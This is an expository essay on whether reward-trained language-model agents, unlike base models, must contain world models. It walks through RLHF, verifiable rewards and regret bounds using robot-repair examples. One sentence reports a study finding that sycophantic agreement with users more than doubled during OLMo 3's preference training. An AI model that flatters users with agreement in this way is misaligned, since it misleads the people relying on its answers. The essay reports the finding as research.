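# Base Models, Reinforcement-Trained Agents and the Claim That Competence Requires a World Model

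## Predicting text, pursuing goals, and the question between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers usually build one in two stages. First they train the network to predict existing text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and on rewards for the answers or actions it produces. Chat assistants have gone through both stages, as have the newer software agents that browse websites or write and run code.

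Researchers have argued for years about whether a predictor of text has a "world model", loosely an internal account of how things work. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent which reliably achieves many multi-step goals must encode in its behaviour an approximation of how its environment responds to its actions. Developers train a base model only to predict, whereas reward training on tasks looks much more like the situation in the theorem. This difference does not show that a language model acquires a world model once reinforcement learning begins, because what the theorem proves about an agent is separate from what training tends to produce.

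### How developers train a base model

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. The average penalty is the prediction loss, and the exponential of that loss is the perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

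Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, so a base model defines a probability distribution over texts. To generate text, a program draws a token from the next-token distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The training loss does not measure helpfulness or truth. A base model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because documents on the internet contain both.

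Training text can include more than prose. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) considers a log that alternates between actions and observations, such as commands typed into a computer and the computer's replies. Predicting the commands teaches the network how someone acts, while predicting the replies teaches it how the computer responds. The same training objective covers both, at least where the data contains such logs.

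### From imitation to reward

Post-training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations of the behaviour they want and train the network to predict them, with much the same loss as before, though it may apply to fewer tokens. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes the training of an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Its developers compute the loss only on the tokens the agent has to write, masking out the instructions and everything the tools returned. At this stage, the agent is therefore not penalised for wrongly predicting what the search engine returned, as a base model trained on the same log would be.

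Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next in the classic recipe, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. The model writes several answers to a prompt, people compare them, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the usual objective as the average over prompts and answers of

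r(x, y)/c − D(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, c is a scaling constant and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The second term holds the model near where it began. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, produced answers that people preferred to those of much larger base models.

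Many developers now also use rewards that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier, which might test whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and then verifiable rewards. The result of a before-and-after comparison can depend on which of these steps it covers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic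 agreement with users more than doubled at the preference step and persisted through the verifiable rewards.

A model can do all of this without interacting with an environment in any interesting sense. Clay and colleagues write text generation as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text, so the model has nothing to discover about how the environment responds.

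When developers train a model on multi-step tasks with tools, the model issues a query or clicks a link, receives text it did not write, and must decide what to do next, perhaps dozens of times before any reward arrives. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists WebRL, RAGEN and WebAgent-R1 among the systems that extended reinforcement learning to such tasks. Large developers combine this training with other kinds. According to *PivotRL* (2026), the post-training of Nemotron-3-Super combined agentic environments with others for reasoning and chat. A model trained by reward on its own multi-step attempts is a reinforcement-trained agent. The reward can come from a language model instead of the world. In *Marco DeepResearch*, one language model graded the answers, and the doubtful cases went to a stronger one.

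### A robot, a machine and an engineer

Richens and colleagues use the example of a maintenance robot to introduce a few exact terms for the theorems. The robot's task is either to repair a faulty machine by carrying out a fixed series of steps, all of which must succeed, or to find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The robot's environment has states (where the robot is, what condition the machine is in) and actions. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the robot uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen. A policy is goal-conditioned if it also takes a stated goal as input, so that the same robot can be told to do different things.

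Suppose the repair has three steps, each of which works with probability 0.9, and the robot finds an engineer in time with probability 0.6. The robot can try only one of the two. Repair succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is the best achievable chance. A robot that always runs for the engineer succeeds with probability 0.6. Its regret, or failure rate δ, is the proportion by which it falls short of the best, which is 1 − 0.6/0.73, or about 0.18. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents whose regret stays below some δ on every goal up to a certain depth n, where depth is the number of sub-goals to be achieved in order. The three-step repair has depth 3.

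If the goal becomes "repair two such machines in a row, or fetch the engineer", all six steps succeed with a probability of only about 0.53, so the robot should switch to fetching. An onlooker who knows the engineer's 0.6 and sees an optimal robot repair in the first case and fetch in the second can work out that each step succeeds with a probability between about 0.84 and 0.92, without inspecting the robot's internals or having it report any probabilities.

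### Three things that go by the name "world model"

Zhu finds the term "world model" to be "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly to include structure, state and dynamics. Here it is safer to keep these three separate.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a model of the environment's dynamics, which can be any approximation of the transition function with bounded error. They recover it from an agent's behaviour, as the onlooker did with the robot. The theorems on competent agents use this definition, and "world model" without qualification will have this meaning from here on.

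Researchers who study the insides of networks often use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read off the position on the board from the network's activations, the numbers passing through it as it runs. This does not establish what the network encodes about the consequences of a move. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent might know a good deal about its environment but plan badly, in which case researchers could find knowledge in its activations that is not evident from its choices.

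Zhu points out that predicting plausible sequences does not imply accurate predictions of what actions cause, especially under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of interaction. Suppose that people who post about repairing a certain machine mostly do so when the repair worked, so that 95 per cent of posts report success. A perfect predictor of posts would give success a probability of 95 per cent, which would be a poor estimate for a robot whose repairs work 73 per cent of the time.

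So low perplexity is weak evidence about dynamics, and a worse text distribution after post-training does not show that the dynamics have gone too.

### What might reward training do?

Some researchers expect experience to give an agent a world model that human text cannot. The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that an agent that imitates human reasoning inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained physical events by spirits. Without contact with real-world data, they write, an agent "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their proposals include rewards that come from the environment and a world model that predicts the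 effects of the agent's actions, such as how a health assistant's advice would change a user's sleep. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

In that essay the two authors allow that the shift may already have begun with language models. Sutton was less accommodating in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but denied that they can predict what will happen. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a prior, a starting point that is good enough to get some answers right and that experience can build on. Sutton rejected this too, arguing that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that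 a system that only imitates has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say.

Sutton's complaint seems too strong for a base model whose training data include logs of what computers did, because the next token in those logs sometimes records what happened next. The complaint has more force against the later stages of training. Sutton himself says that an agent's transition model is "not learned from reward" but from seeing what followed its actions. If developers mask the tool responses in the training loss and reward only the final answer, the agent gets no direct training in predicting those responses, and it learns about its environment only when that knowledge helps it succeed.

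Both men still hold this position. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast about his new company Oak Lab, Sutton objected that a language model's weights don't change once people are using it. He also claimed that no existing system learns a model and then plans with it. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, immediately narrowed that claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered for itself. Silver has founded Ineffable Intelligence, and world models are central to his plan, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

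A second camp expects reward mainly to draw out what the base model already has. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as "a sculptor, not a source", meaning that reward can only strengthen behaviour the model sometimes produces without it. Clay and colleagues tested this on a very small scale by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5 per cent chance of producing it learned to do so after some 40 steps without progress, while another that began at about 0.5 per cent never did. But they also found that reinforcement learning could teach behaviour with almost no initial probability if the reward was dense, giving partial credit for getting closer. Their evidence therefore suggests that the limit applies to sparse rewards. Agent training uses both sparse and dense rewards, since some developers reward only the outcome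 and others reward single turns, as in *PivotRL*. Producing a film quotation is also very different from learning a transition function, so the result applies to world models only by analogy.

Reward training may also erode the model. Sutton told Patel that training a deep network on something new will often "catastrophically interfere" with what it learned before. Developers included the KL term in the objective partly because they feared this, and Clay and colleagues give the loss of fluent language as one reason for it. When they gave random rewards over a broad range of prompts, the models' capabilities degraded, though no developer would train a product that way. The loss of predictive accuracy that researchers have measured after RLHF is a more realistic worry, but it is a loss in the distribution over text.

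These expectations can all be partly right. Training an agent on websites might make it better at predicting what a click will do, mostly by building on what it had read about websites, but worse at predicting how people's sentences will end.

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for any agent that meets the regret bound, "regardless of the details of its training and architecture". The theorem would therefore apply to a base model that met the bound when given goals in its prompt, but not to an agent that still missed it after a million rewarded attempts. Reward training affects whether the theorem applies only when it makes a network meet a bound it previously missed. Experiments and measurements are needed to show how often that happens, for which goals and in which environments, and how much of its other knowledge the network loses.

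## What low regret proves about an agent, however it was trained

In the robot example, an onlooker narrowed down the chance that a repair step works by watching whether the robot repaired the machine or went for help. Richens and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a general procedure. An onlooker gives the agent suitable goals, notes its first action on each, and uses these choices to estimate every transition probability in the environment. The lower the agent's regret and the deeper the goals, the closer the estimates must be to the true probabilities.

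Richens and colleagues start from a policy and goals and look for the world model. Two older problems involve the same three elements. Planning is the search for a policy given a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a goal given a world model and a policy.

### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, with at least two actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
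- The transition probabilities stay the same over time (the environment is "stationary").
- From every state, some sequence of actions has a chance of reaching every other state (the environment is "communicating"). A robot that can wreck a machine beyond repair is not in such an environment.
- The policy is deterministic, so the agent always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.
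- The agent's regret is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less.

Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". A sub-goal is to take a certain action, or to reach a certain state either at the next step or eventually.

Write P for the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ with

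|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the bound is 0.25 at depth 11 and about 0.08 at depth 101. Halving the error requires roughly four times the depth. For agents that are close to perfect, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

With δ at 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it maintains that ratio up to depth 1,001, its policy must still determine a P of 0.5 to within about 0.07.

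The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in a hundred, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.016. This is larger than the probability of an accident, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with some regret, or with a limited depth, need not have learned every rare transition.

### Reading a probability off a series of bets

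Suppose a machine sometimes stalls, and when a robot presses its reset button, it restarts with probability 0.7. The robot can always cause another stall. An onlooker who doesn't know the probability gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can light a green lamp, then press reset on ten stalls and get at most k restarts, or it can light a red lamp, then press reset on ten stalls and get more than k restarts.

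The first action commits the robot to one branch. Once it has lit the green lamp, it can succeed only if at most k of its ten presses lead to a restart. The goal fixes what the robot must do at every stall, so it can choose only how to get back to a stalled machine. In a communicating environment it can get back with probability 1, and the goal sets no deadline. Its best chance of success on the green branch is therefore the probability that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads comes up heads at most k times in ten throws. On the other branch, it is the probability of more than k heads.

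| k | Chance of at most k restarts | Chance of more than k restarts | Better bet | Regret of the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than k | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most k | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k | 0.82 |

The onlooker raises k one step at a time. A perfect robot lights the red lamp for each k up to 6 and the green lamp from k = 7 onward. The switch comes at 7 out of 10, so the onlooker estimates P as 0.7.

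Now suppose the robot's regret can be as high as 0.4. At k = 7 it may still light the red lamp, since the regret of that bet is 0.38. If it does, it switches at k = 8, and the onlooker's estimate is 0.8. The robot cannot switch later, because the wrong bet at k = 8 has a regret of 0.82. It cannot switch early either, because the wrong bet at k = 6 has a regret of 0.46. The actual error is 0.1, and the theorem allows about 0.19.

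The general proof is similar. The regret bound implies that, for the switching point k*, the chance of at most k* successes and the chance of at least k* successes are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). When δ is 0, this fraction is a half and k* is the median number of successes. As δ grows, k* may be further from the median. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean, implies that k* is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the mean NP, where N is the number of tries. Dividing this distance by N gives a bound on the error in the estimate of P.

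Each try counts as two sub-goals, since the robot must reach the stalled machine and press reset, and then get the right result. The opening action adds one more, so N tries make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Five tries have depth 11, ten have depth 21, and fifty have depth 101.

The proof needs only goals of this form, called diagnostic goals. Theorem 1 assumes low regret on every goal up to depth n, but the onlooker uses only one goal for each value of k to estimate a transition. A binary search reduces this to about four goals for ten tries. The onlooker does not need to see the machine restart.

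One can object, with some justification, that a diagnostic goal is a disguised question about a probability, so assuming competence on such goals amounts to assuming the knowledge. Richens and colleagues would answer that competence is the safer assumption because people can measure it, and they expect that many other sets of simple tasks would work as well. But the objection shows how much the result depends on assuming competence. An agent could do well on every task its developers care about and still choose badly between "at most seven restarts" and "more than seven".

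Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, but do not prove that the agent uses it to plan. An engineer could write a table listing the correct lamp for every goal, and a robot that looked up its answers there would satisfy the theorem without planning.

Two older theorems resemble Theorem 1 but prove less. People often cite the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, for the claim that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that a certain kind of optimal controller has a deterministic policy, and a controller that does the same thing in every state has one too. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 assigns beliefs to any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms, but those beliefs may be false, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the actual probabilities in the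 environment.

### Immediate goals are not enough

The bound has a zero in its denominator at n = 1. This could mean that agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a world model, or only that the method fails for them. Richens and colleagues settled the question with Theorem 2, which covers goals that the agent must achieve directly after its first action. They proved that even an agent that is optimal on all such goals gives an onlooker no bound on any transition probability.

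Suppose the robot has two reset buttons, and presses the left one whenever the goal is a running machine at the next step. If the robot is optimal, the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one. But its choice would be optimal whether both buttons always work, both work half the time, or neither ever does. The proof applies this reasoning to the whole environment. An optimal agent's choices on immediate goals are always consistent with an environment in which all actions have the same effects, and the probability of any particular effect in that environment could be anything from 0 to 1.

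An immediate goal makes the agent compare one action with another, while a diagnostic goal makes it commit to a prediction about a single action before trying it. Even the smallest diagnostic goal, which has one try, k = 0 and depth 3, shows whether P is above or below a half, provided the agent is perfect.

### Random choices, hidden states and shorter goals

Theorem 1 excludes agents that choose at random, as programs usually do when they generate text with a language model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction for agents with δ below 1/2.

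The limit of 1/2 comes from the either-or form of the goals. One of the two branches always comes true if the agent completes its tries, so an agent that picks its lamp by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time, whatever P is. The best achievable chance of success is at most 1, so this agent's regret is at most 1/2 even if it knows nothing about P.

Below 1/2, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the gap between the two is large enough. For δ = 0.2, it must do so if the better bet has a chance above 0.625. In the reset example, this forces the robot to favour "more than six", which has a chance of 0.65. It does not force the robot to favour "at most seven", which has a chance of 0.62, although a deterministic robot with the same regret bound would have to choose it. A random policy therefore gives away a little less. With L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)], Cifuentes's bound for N tries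 is

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the weaker bound is 0.13 at depth 101, where the deterministic bound was 0.08. At depth 11 it is 0.64, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5. Cifuentes finds the weaker bound reasonable because random methods often require less understanding. For example, a simple randomised method can test whether a number is prime, while the known efficient method without randomness relies on deeper mathematics.

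He also dropped the assumption that the agent sees the true state, but kept the goals about true states. The robot may not be able to tell whether the machine has restarted, but restarts still count toward the goal. The same bound holds because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders and presses things at random will eventually press reset on ten stalls, whatever it sees. The best chance of success on each branch therefore stays the same, and only the first action requires knowledge.

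Oddly, this implies that even an agent that observes nothing must encode the transition probabilities if it has low regret, though the theorem doesn't cover how such an agent could come to have low regret. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and describes where it might fail. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind the observations. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because random wandering would no longer be the best policy.

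Cifuentes's last improvement reduces the number and complexity of the goals. A diagnostic goal with ten tries is long when written out in full, because there are 1,024 possible sequences of restarts and failures. He shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. The robot bets either on some number of restarts in a row or on some number of failures in a row. With P = 0.7, three restarts in a row have a probability of 0.34 and a single failure has a probability of 0.30, so a perfect robot bets on the restarts. Four restarts in a row have a probability of 0.24, so if the choice is between those and a single failure, it bets on the failure. An onlooker can infer from the first choice that P is at least 0.68, and from the second that it is at most about 0.72.

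For deterministic policies with δ below 1/2, the error with such goals shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 1. But even a perfect agent almost always fails at the longer goals. If P is 0.5, the chance of fifty restarts in a row is below one in a million billion, so nobody could measure an agent's regret on that goal by counting successes. This problem doesn't arise with the original diagnostic goals, because the better option always has at least an even chance of success.

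### Low regret on average

An agent that is certain to fail at even one achievable goal has a worst-case regret of 1, and Theorem 1 then gives no useful bound. In an experiment, Richens and colleagues still recovered a good world model from such agents, as long as their average regret was low. Nayebi (2026) has since proved a theorem for average regret over the diagnostic goals in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, and it also allows random policies.

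His argument depends on how much a wrong bet costs. Let m be the distance between the better bet's chance and a half. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w has a regret of

w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

In the reset example, m is about 0.12 at k = 7. A robot that always made the wrong bet there would have a regret of 0.38, and one that did so half the time would have a regret of 0.19. If m is close to zero, wrong bets add almost no regret, so we can infer little from low regret about what the agent will choose. Low regret rules out frequent wrong bets when m is large. With many tries, most values of k are far from the expected number of successes, so m is large for most of the goals.

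Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all values of k, and turns the sum into an estimate of P. For N tries and an average regret of d, he shows that the average error over all transitions is at most

t/√N + d/c,

plus a term of order 1/N. Here c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)], and γ is any number between 0 and 1/2 that one cares to choose. With γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67, so an average regret of 0.04 allows an average error of 0.06 even after the first term has vanished. A larger γ brings this down towards 0.04, but never below it.

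Under Theorem 1, greater depth drives the error to zero for any δ below 1. Averaging weakens this guarantee, because an agent with low average regret may stay badly wrong about a small part of its environment at any depth. That part could matter a great deal, for instance if it contained the actions that destroy data.

Both theorems are also limited in the kind of knowledge they can reveal. Nayebi points out that the transition function does not in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. An onlooker could learn that each of two reset buttons works 70 per cent of the time, but not whether the second would have worked on a stall where the first failed. Richens and colleagues add that the transition function need not determine which of two simultaneous changes causes the other.

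### What an agent must remember

When the state is hidden, Nayebi avoids Cifuentes's odd case by stating the goals in terms of what the agent can observe. The agent gets a fixed sequence of actions and bets on whether a given event will appear in the observations that follow. Then the actions are carried out.

Low average regret again means that the agent rarely bets wrong, except on close calls. But its bets do not generally reveal the probabilities. If a pressure gauge will fall with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, the best bet is the same in both. Nayebi constructs two environments whose probabilities differ but where the best choice is the same for every possible bet of this kind, so someone watching a perfect agent's bets could never tell which environment it was in.

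Nayebi estimates the probability of an event by having the agent choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeating the choice with different lotteries. If the agent prefers the event to a 0.5 lottery but prefers a 0.7 lottery to the event, the event's probability is roughly between 0.5 and 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of d, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, that is 0.0025, or a typical error of no more than 0.05. Each history and event of interest requires a separate set of choices. Under stronger assumptions, Nayebi also recovers a compact set of rules for how the predictions change with each action and observation.

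He also proves that low regret can require memory. Suppose the robot's gauge shows the same reading in two situations, but in one of them the robot heard a bang a minute earlier. The machine will fail its next check with probability 0.8 if there was a bang and 0.2 if there wasn't. A robot that remembers only the latest reading has to bet the same way in both situations, and its regret averages 0.375 over the two however it mixes its bets. A robot with a lower average must have stored some information about the bang.

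The belief state, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given everything the agent has observed, would be a sufficient memory. Earlier work had shown that an agent can act optimally using its belief state. Nayebi shows that some memory of this kind is also necessary, but only for distinctions that change a confident bet. An agent can forget the bang without regret if no goal depends on it.

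### Partial world models and a test with blocks

It would be strange to require an agent to predict the effect of every action in every state, including actions that no sensible agent would take. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), which Richens co-authored, proves a version of the theorem for a partial world model. The paper defines an "affordance" as a state paired with an action that does more or less what the agent intends in that state. For example, a gripper affords picking up a block when it is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. An action can also be a whole skill, such as moving the red block to a given place.

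They measure regret as the difference between the best possible chance of success and the agent's own, and allow it to exceed a limit ζ on any given task with probability up to δ. They then show that a deterministic agent's policy determines the transition probabilities for the afforded actions to within an error that is probably small. For fifty tries with ζ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the error exceeds 0.19 with probability at most 3 per cent.

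The proof assumes that the agent's errors on different tasks are independent, which seems doubtful. If the robot behaves as though the reset button works 90 per cent of the time, it will bet wrongly at both k = 7 and k = 8 for the same reason. Mistaken models produce clusters of errors, and the guarantee is weakest when errors cluster.

Khetarpal and colleagues present their theorem as a result about agents that achieve "language-conditioned intents", the results an agent aims for when instructed in words. But the goals in the proof are logical formulas over states and actions, much as in Theorem 1. The theorem applies equally to agents that receive their goals in some other form, so it does not show that anything about language produces a world model.

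Their experiment does involve a language model. A simulated robot arm had to move coloured blocks close to each other on a table. The experimenters gave a pre-trained, text-only model the current state, an action and four worked examples, and asked it to predict the next state. A search program, limited to four simulations, used these predictions to look ahead. In one version, the program searched over all actions. In the other, the language model first listed the actions that made sense under written rules, for example, that a block can be moved only when nothing is on top of it.

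With three blocks, the search over all actions never found a rewarded state within its budget, and the robot did not finish within ten steps. When the search used the model's list of sensible actions, it found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. With a correct list supplied by a program, the robot finished in two. The model's list also helped with more blocks. With seven, the average reward in the simulator rose from −0.84 to 0.21 (standard deviation 0.62), although this was over only four runs. In a separate stacking task, the search failed badly when the list was wrong, even though it used the simulator itself as a perfect world model.

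These results support the idea that a language model can help a planner by narrowing its options, but they do not show that the language model met the theorem's premise. The theorem derives a world model from the choices of an agent with low regret. In the experiment, the researchers asked the language model for predictions directly, and a search program chose the actions. The researchers measured search scores and rewards, and did not compare the model's own choices with those of the best possible agent on goals up to a given depth. The search over all actions failed, but it used only four simulations, which is very few for a search of that size, so its failure does not show that the model's predictions were bad.

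A model labelled "pre-trained" isn't necessarily a base model, since people often use the term for models that have also gone through post-training. So the experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of model.

### Training history is not a premise

None of these proofs depends on how the agent was trained, because the onlooker's calculation uses only the agent's choices. If a base model and a reinforcement-trained agent make the same choices on the diagnostic goals, the onlooker gets the same estimates from both, and if their regret is low enough, those estimates carry the same guarantee.

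Suppose, though, that developers have trained a robot by rewarding it for restarting stalled machines quickly, and it has learned to press reset at once. The onlooker now asks it to bet on the number of restarts in ten presses. The robot has never seen a goal like this, and it lights the green lamp every time because the instruction mentions green first. At k = 0, green is a bet that all ten presses will fail, so the robot's regret is almost 1. Theorem 1 therefore implies almost nothing about this robot, despite its excellent record at the task it learned.

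A robot whose regret exceeds δ may still have a world model, since it may know how the button behaves but plan badly. The proof does imply, however, that if an agent's choices on the diagnostic goals give an estimate with a larger error than the bound allows, the agent's regret must exceed δ on at least one of those goals.

As far as these theorems go, reward training can change only the size of δ and the depth to which it holds. For P = 0.5 and goals up to depth 101, cutting a deterministic agent's regret from 0.9 to 0.2 would lower the guaranteed error bound from about 0.22 to 0.08. The estimates might hardly change, because they could already have been accurate.

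## What low prediction loss proves about a base model

Developers do not train a base model to pursue goals, so its regret on the diagnostic goals may be close to 1. The theorems on competent agents would then imply almost nothing about it. But if its prediction loss is close to the lowest possible, its probabilities must be close to the true ones in every context that comes up often enough. In some contexts, the true probabilities include the transition probabilities of an environment.

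### From a loss to an error

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. For a fair coin, for example, its loss is 0.69 nats per toss. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) A model's excess loss L is its average loss per token minus that of a perfect predictor. An L of 0.001 nats makes the model's perplexity about 0.1 per cent higher than a perfect predictor's.

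Write f for the frequency of a context, meaning the share of all predictions that the model makes in that context. Write D for the KL divergence of the model's next-token probabilities from the true ones there. L is the sum of f × D over all contexts. No term in this sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total:

f × D ≤ L, and therefore D ≤ L/f.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a divergence into an ordinary difference between probabilities. If an event has true probability P and the model gives it probability Q, then |P − Q| ≤ √(D/2). Putting the two together gives

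|P − Q| ≤ √(L/(2f)).

| Frequency f of the context | Bound for L = 0.001 | Bound for L = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | none (above 1) | 0.71 |

The error on a single context can come near the bound only if that context accounts for nearly all of the excess loss, which requires the model to be almost perfect everywhere else.

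Long contexts almost never recur word for word, so f is tiny for any one of them. But the bound also holds for the average error over a class of contexts, where f is the class's share of all predictions. Suppose one prediction in a hundred directly follows a log entry recording that someone pressed the reset button on a stalled machine, and the machine restarts 70 per cent of the time. A model with L = 0.001 must then give a restart an average probability between 0.48 and 0.92.

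Nobody knows L for ordinary text because, as *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out, it depends on the true distribution of the text, which is unknown. Developers can measure only the total loss, which is an upper limit on L and usually a very loose one. But they can compare two models on the same text, because the unknown part of the loss cancels and the difference between the total losses equals the difference in L.

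### How the loss bound differs from the regret bound

Theorem 1 assumes competence on every goal up to some depth, and it bounds the error on every transition. A goal can include going to a state the agent has rarely visited and betting on what will happen there, so the bound is just as strong for unusual states as for common ones. Prediction loss is an average, so its bound weakens as a context becomes rarer. Nayebi's theorem also starts from an average, but it weights all transitions equally, while prediction loss weights them by how often they occur in text.

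The loss bound also concerns text. It becomes a bound on a world model only if the text accurately records states, actions and results, and the context includes the state, or at least everything about it that influenced the choice of action. Under those conditions, the probability that a result comes next in the log is the probability that the action has that result.

The loss bound is stricter than Theorem 1 in one respect, because the logarithmic penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite. For an accident that happens one time in a hundred, Theorem 1 could allow an estimate of zero even at depth 101. Under the loss bound, if the context has a frequency of 0.1 and L is 0.001, the model must give the accident a probability of at least about 1 in 600, which is still a poor estimate. This guarantee depends on the true L, though, and measurements may miss part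 of it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an outcome so rare that it never appears in the training data. A model fitted to the observed frequencies gives it zero probability, so the model's true excess loss is infinite, but a test set that also lacks the outcome would not reveal the problem.

### Why a good predictor has to track hidden states

Text seldom gives the full state of what it describes, so a predictor often has to infer it. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The predictor sees only the tosses.

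Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 0.7. If the first toss is a head, the probability that the coin is the biased one rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.643. The chance of another head is then 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5, or 0.757. After two heads, the probability of the biased coin is 0.764, and the chance of a third head is 0.806.

The predictor needs only one number from the past, the probability that the coin is the biased one, which is called the belief state. A head followed by a tail leads to the same belief state as a tail followed by a head, so the predictor doesn't need to store the order of the flips.

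A predictor that remembered only the latest toss would give heads a probability of 0.757 after any head. The correct probability is 0.806 after two heads and 0.606 after a tail and then a head. Averaged over all possible pairs of first and second tosses, this predictor has an excess loss of about 0.014 nats on the third toss. Any predictor with a lower excess loss on the third toss must make some use of the first. Nayebi's argument that low regret can require memory has much the same form, but uses bets instead of predictions.

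In most processes of interest the hidden state also changes along the way. Let b(i) be the current probability of state i, and let T_x(i, j) be the chance that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new probability of state j is proportional to

the sum over i of b(i) × T_x(i, j).

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any summary of the past that supports the same predictions about the whole future as the past itself does.

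A model trained to predict the next token needs to keep more information than the next token alone requires. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using examples that include a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A predictor that joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 can be sure that a random digit comes next. If it sees 1, 0 instead, the process is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. After either pair, the next digit is 0 with probability one half. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the pair was 0, 1, and is 0 only a quarter of the time if the pair was 1, 0. A predictor that treated the two pairs alike could still predict the next token as well as possible, but it would do badly on the one after.

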